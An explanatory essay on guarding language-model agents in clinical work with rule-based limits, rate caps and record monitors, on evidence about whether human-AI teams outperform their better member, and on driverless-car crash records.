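Some treatments do resemble vehicle control. Automated insulin pumps adjust the dose using a sensor that measures glucose every few minutes. Stopping the insulin would be dangerous within hours for a person with type 1 diabetes. So if Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which American regulators approved in 2016, can't rely on its sensor, it switches to a conservative fixed rate for up to 90 minutes and then returns to a dosing schedule set in advance. The fallback is safe for a while, which gives the patient time to fix the problem.

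### Limits for language-model agents

Designers can restrict what a language-model agent is able to do when it renews prescriptions or orders tests. The restriction has to be in an ordinary program between the agent and the pharmacy, because the agent may misread an instruction in its prompt.

The simplest limit is a list of permitted actions, like the one that stops Utah's renewal service from renewing controlled drugs. Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested a more flexible version in *AgentSpec* (2025). Each rule specifies an event, a condition to check and a response, such as blocking the action or asking the user. The rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by agents that write and run code, and all hazardous actions in a set of robot tasks. They added only milliseconds of delay.

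How well those rules worked depended on who wrote them. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the robots, nearly all the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed about 29% of the hazards. These were benchmark tasks with known dangers, so a hospital's first set of rules will probably miss more.

Another approach is to make the agent's steps reversible. In *STRATUS* (2025), Chen and colleagues built agents that repair faults in cloud computing systems and can undo a repair that makes things worse. On two sets of test problems, they fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents. The designs differed in other ways, so the undo function may not explain the whole gain. A hospital could use this approach for a drug order that the pharmacy hasn't filled, but not for a dose the patient has swallowed.

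Dose limits are easy to program because the software only has to compare a number with a maximum. But the limit must apply to the total. If an agent may renew 30 tablets at a time and renews the same prescription three times in a week, the patient has 90 tablets even though each renewal was within the limit.

A calculation like the one for stopping distance applies here. If an agent can issue 60 renewals an hour and staff need two hours to notice a fault and shut the agent down, up to 120 wrong renewals go out in the worst case. A cap of 20 an hour reduces that to 40. If the system instead holds every renewal for three hours, staff can cancel all the wrong ones before they are sent, but every patient waits. That delay may be acceptable for a routine renewal but not for an antibiotic.

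A program that only screens an agent's orders can't catch a test the agent never ordered. Auto GCAS avoids this gap because it monitors the aircraft, so it responds equally to a pilot who dives and to one who fails to pull up. To catch omissions, a hospital needs a monitor that checks the patient's record, such as one that alerts a physician whenever a kidney test is overdue or its result has crossed a threshold, regardless of what the agent has done.

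Such a monitor still covers only the dangers that someone thought to list. Neogi and colleagues expect that even highly automated new aircraft will rely on people to handle unlisted dangers for the foreseeable future.

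## Do teams outperform their best single member?

A person added to an AI system can correct its errors but can also introduce new ones. An operator with a very accurate model may therefore do better to let it work alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that had each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023.

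### Better than the person, worse than the better member

To combine such different experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a scale called Hedges' g. Leaving out a minor correction for small samples,

g = (team's average score − comparison's average score) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If it is 10 points on a test, a g of 0.5 means the team scored five points higher. This scale lets researchers pool results from bird identification and medical diagnosis, but it doesn't measure harm.

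| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval | Difference if the standard deviation is 10 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 | +6.4 |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 | −2.3 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 | −5.4 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 | +4.6 |

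On average in the experiments, human-AI teams did better than people working alone but worse than the better of the two members working alone. The gap was largest when the AI was the better member.

These averages cover very different results, so a hospital can't use them to predict its own. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that 97.7% of the variation in the synergy results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. Teams did worse than their better member when choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27), and possibly better when creating something, such as text or images (g = +0.19, which could be chance). *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall shortfall disappears if the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023.

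The comparison is also demanding because it assumes that the operator already knows whether the person or the AI is better. If the operator is unsure, a team that always performs slightly worse than the better member may still be a reasonable choice.

### Why a better AI leaves less room for help

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which the interface and the AI's accuracy were the same across different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

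Arithmetic explains part of the pattern too. A person who can overrule an AI improves on it only if she corrects more wrong answers than she spoils right ones. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that she corrects, and x the share of its right answers that she changes to wrong ones. The team beats the AI alone if

ec > (1 − e)x

Suppose a human reviewer corrects 40% of the AI's errors and spoils 2% of its right answers. If the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, she corrects 40 and spoils 18, which leaves 78 errors. If a newer AI is wrong in only 20 cases, she corrects eight and spoils about 20, which leaves about 32 errors, more than the AI would make alone. Her review now adds errors, even though she is as accurate as before. With an AI that is wrong in 0.5% of cases, she would add errors if she spoiled more than about one right answer in 500.

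Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive formal conditions for synergy from the same idea, that each member must correct the other's errors. In seven clinical case studies, they also find a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI leads people to correct it less often, so c and e in the formula fall together. But they find that synergy is still possible despite automation bias if the person and the AI tend to be wrong on different cases.

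### One design, tested many times

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, an AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. The average result across the three was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so it could easily be due to chance.

The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence against a common arrangement in which a less accurate person can overrule a more accurate AI on any case. It provides very little evidence about deferral, verified hand-offs or simple backups. A simple backup, such as a program that blocks overdoses, does not reconsider the diagnosis, so it has few chances to make a right answer wrong.

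The people in the experiments also had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study gave participants one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only ten of the papers included any feedback on which answers were right.

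Teams performed clearly worse than their better member when people received explanations from the AI but no feedback (g = −0.31). When people received both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its interval included zero. Explanations may help only after people have seen whether earlier ones were right. Berger and colleagues caution that none of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so the studies that provided it may also have differed in other ways.

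Feedback is hard to arrange in some clinical work. A radiologist can learn the result of a biopsy within days, but a physician who renews a prescription may never hear what happened to the patient. Berger and colleagues note that noisy or late feedback can obstruct learning.

### Doctors working with AI

Results from healthcare are similar. Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. Qian (2026) reports in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence with it. This is a reason not to make reviewers always judge before seeing the AI's output, at least if the aim is average accuracy.

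The evidence on language models is thinner. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies up to June 2025. Two of them suggested that help from a model raised scores for diagnosis and management by about five percentage points. But a new study's result would probably fall anywhere from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41, a range too wide to plan with. Teams did not consistently beat the AI alone.

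Individual trials are more informative. In the first, which Sánchez reviews, access to GPT-4 barely changed physicians' diagnostic reasoning scores, although the model alone scored far higher. The researchers suspected that the physicians did not know how to question it well.

Everett and colleagues therefore changed how doctors and the model worked together in *From Tool to Teammate*, the trial described earlier that compared seeing the AI's opinion first with seeing it second. Their customised GPT-4 also wrote a synthesis that listed where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and criticised both opinions. Graders who did not know the source of each answer scored 254 attempts at six cases based on real patients.

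The AI alone scored 87% (the paper's abstract gives 90%), higher than either group of doctors. The gap between the teams and the AI could be due to chance, partly because the researchers graded only 30 of the AI's own answers. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most for treatment.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* used difficult kidney cases and a newer model, GPT-5. The table gives the scores from all three trials. The tests differed, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

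| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, free access | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| GPT-4, structured collaboration | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |
| GPT-5, kidney cases | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

Structured collaboration closed most of the gap that remained with free access, but the team never outperformed its best single member. The smaller gap suggests that how the team is arranged matters even when the model is nearly the same.

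One reason may be that the second opinion was not independent, even though Everett and colleagues told the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* reports that, in a sample of 58 cases, the model reproduced all of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. Telling a model to analyse the case first is therefore not an adequate replacement for withholding the physician's answer.

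People and models can also make the same errors without any contact. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. With an assistant that listened and suggested diagnoses, the doctors' top three diagnoses included a correct one in 74.6% of consultations, up from 62.3% without it.

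The assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, whether or not the doctor could see them. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it put forward the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. The difference is a rough measure of automation bias, though it could be due to chance. The 38.8% is a rough measure of how often a doctor independently makes the same mistake as this AI, and it is high enough to limit how many of each other's mistakes they could catch. However, the cases were deliberately difficult, and the company that makes the assistant employs one of the researchers.

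Many studies could not have shown whether a team did worse than the AI alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 86% of which reported positive results. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported the AI's score alone. Few of the 140 studies tracked patient outcomes.

### The argument for AI alone

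In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the physician and former White House adviser Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla and two colleagues. The essay uses this kind of evidence to argue that AI alone will probably give better care than physicians or physician-AI teams in five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing by guideline and managing chronic disease.

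The argument has three steps. First, AI already matches or beats physicians at these tasks in tests. Second, the gap will widen, because models are improving while physicians who rely on them may lose skill. Third, once the AI is consistently better, letting physicians overrule it will do more harm than good, as Vaccaro and colleagues found on average.

*Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) summarizes tests in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. In 159 simulated consultations, a Google system prescribed appropriate treatment 90% of the time, compared with 37% for primary care physicians. Developers have since replaced these models with better ones, so the results probably understate what AI can do now.

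AI also works without a specialist in one narrow part of medicine. Sánchez describes a trial of a system that examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, with no specialist rereading the images. In 900 patients, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it. Both results met the targets its developers had set in advance for the US regulator.

The essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Nearly all of its evidence comes from written cases and simulations. Two of its four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. One heads an AI clinic company, and the other is an investor in that company and in OpenAI.

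John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and doubted that people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). His argument is about what patients want and doesn't address the evidence on accuracy.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician argues that decades of work on healthcare quality have shown that improving a measurable step, such as following a guideline, doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. His example is the Kenyan trial in which AI Consult improved records but had no measurable effect on treatment failure.

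But the clinicians in that trial could ignore the AI and often did, so Emanuel and his colleagues could take it as support for their own view. The trial does not show what the AI would have achieved alone. Researchers would need strong evidence of safety before starting a trial in which an AI treats patients alone.

The third step of their argument is also weaker than it looks, because it counts only against giving a physician a veto on every case. She could instead take the cases where the AI's confidence is low, examine a random sample of its decisions, or see only the cases that an independent check has flagged.

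### The crash record of driverless cars

Driverless taxis provide the best evidence that AI can do safety-critical work without a person at the controls, because the evidence comes from real streets. Waymo's latest analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles in five American metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of roughly 1,025. They had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

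To get such figures, Waymo multiplies the rate at which human drivers crash on surface streets in the same areas by the distance its own cars drove. It then compares the result with the crashes it has reported to the federal regulator. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, including those in which another driver hits its car from behind at a red light.

Other sources matter because the company has an interest in the answer. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a comparison by Kusano and colleagues covering the first 7.1 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims. Insurers usually pay such claims only if their customer is liable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, made its own comparison, which TechSpot reported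 in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

| Comparison | Distance (million miles) | Reduction against human drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kusano and colleagues | 7.1 | 55% in police-reported crashes, 80% in injury crashes |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 | 88% in property claims, 92% in injury claims |
| IIHS | about 50 | 68% in crashes |
| Waymo | more than 270 | 82% in injury crashes, 95% in serious-injury crashes |

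The insurance study also compared Waymo with people driving the newest cars, which have features such as automatic braking. The reductions were nearly as large (86% and 90%), so these features don't explain the result.

The results vary by city. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rates were 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception to Waymo's favorable results.

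Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on driverless crashes are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers' crashes. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so beating it does not show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

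The most severe crashes are still too few to measure precisely. Through March 2026, Waymo's safety data show 47 fewer serious-injury crashes, a 94% reduction, which implies about three instead of 50. With a count of three, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, which is large even at the lower end. The comparison is much weaker for deaths, because at the US average of a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, only three or four people would have died over Waymo's whole distance.

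This record is good evidence against the view that safety-critical work always needs a person watching every moment. But the crash figures measure the driving model together with its safeguards, so they don't show how capable the model is on its own. Waymo's cars have overlapping cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers), along with backup steering and braking. Remote staff respond to the cars' requests for guidance, and the company keeps the cars to mapped areas and can suspend service in a storm. The figures also don't compare the cars with the same cars under a trained safety driver, so they can't show whether adding one would prevent crashes or cause them.

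### What an average can hide

Accuracy counts every error equally, even though some errors harm patients or passengers more than others. Suppose an AI working alone on 10,000 prescription renewals makes 100 minor errors and ten severe ones. With a physician who can overrule it, the team makes 150 minor errors and four severe ones. The AI alone is more accurate, with 110 errors against 154. But the team makes six fewer severe errors and 50 more minor ones, so it is safer if a severe error is more than about eight times as harmful as a minor one, as an overdose surely is compared with a late refill.

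The reverse can also happen. A physician might correct many small mistakes but talk the team out of the right answer in the one case that matters most. You can't tell from an average which of the two happened, and most of the experiments in the meta-analysis reported only averages.

Tests can also differ from practice. Sánchez describes an AI model that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When independent researchers tested it, the model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher risk score than one who did not only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The hospitals had not noticed the problem in routine use. A vignette is also easier to assess than a patient, because someone has already chosen the relevant facts and written them down.

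The last reply to the capability position, from Gonzalez and colleagues, is that people must remain accountable for consequential decisions because AI cannot bear responsibility for harm. They would have people set the goals and limits and approve important decisions, while the AI keeps records and checks that decisions follow the rules. Existing institutions are also set up for human responsibility. Epocrates notes that American payment rules have no category for care without a clinician, and that under liability law a human is expected to supervise.

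A person can be accountable for a system without approving every output, by being responsible for deciding to use it, setting its limits and stopping it when it goes wrong. A physician who signs 200 renewals an hour is formally accountable for errors but has little chance to prevent them. If the company or the hospital were accountable instead, it would have more reason to measure those errors.

### What a fair comparison would measure

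*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that researchers should compare physicians who have AI with physicians who don't, because hospitals use AI to assist physicians. This comparison can show whether AI helps physicians, but not whether the team does better or worse than the AI would alone. A fair trial needs at least three groups: current practice, the AI alone with its automatic checks and backup, and the full team as the hospital would run it, with the same staff and time pressure as on the ward.

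*Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes a cheaper first step that a hospital can take before exposing patients to any change. Clinicians record their diagnosis and plan without AI. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and scores both against a standard it chose beforehand. The following results are from an invented example with 1,000 cases.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
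| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinician makes 95 errors and the model 75. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases, but they are both wrong in 15, a correlation of about 0.1. A team that always chose the right answer when either member had it would make only those 15 errors. The table therefore shows how much synergy is possible, though not how much of it real people would achieve.

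*Complementary Vulnerabilities* recommends sending disagreements to a second clinician who has seen neither answer. The example has 140 disagreements if the two members give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong. Always following the model would leave 75 errors, and the second clinician would leave fewer only if she is right in more than 57% of the disagreements. Someone who is right on 90% of ordinary cases might manage this, but disagreements tend to be the harder cases, so the hospital would have to measure her accuracy on them.

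The hospital then has to repeat the audit with clinicians using the model, because working together can change the errors each makes. It should report the team's performance separately for cases where the AI is right, mediocre and wrong, as the Ohio State researchers urged. It can also use those results to estimate the effect of upgrading the AI. A physician who corrects 40% of the AI's errors and spoils 2% of its right answers makes the team more accurate than the AI alone until the AI's error rate falls below about 5%, provided her behaviour stays the same.

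Testing whether an arrangement reduces severe errors takes many cases because these errors are rare. If 1% of cases involve serious harm, an audit of 1,000 cases will contain about ten of them, which is enough to notice a problem but too few to measure it well. A simple randomized trial would need about 4,700 cases in each group to show reliably that one arrangement halves severe errors from 1% to 0.5%. It would need about 47,000 in each group to show a drop from 0.1% to 0.05%.

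Even the overlap between errors is hard to measure precisely. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* suggests rejecting a pairing if the two members are wrong together more than 1.2 times as often as independence predicts. At the error rates in the example, a pair with independent errors would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could collect that many cases with a verified answer alone, so several would have to pool theirs.

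Finally, the comparison has to include the person's time. If a physician spends two minutes on each of the 10,000 renewals and prevents six severe errors, the work takes her about 333 hours, or 56 hours per error prevented. That may be a good use of her time, but if she could prevent ten severe errors by spending those 333 hours telephoning patients with overdue blood tests, the hospital should have her do that and find a less time-consuming check for the renewals.
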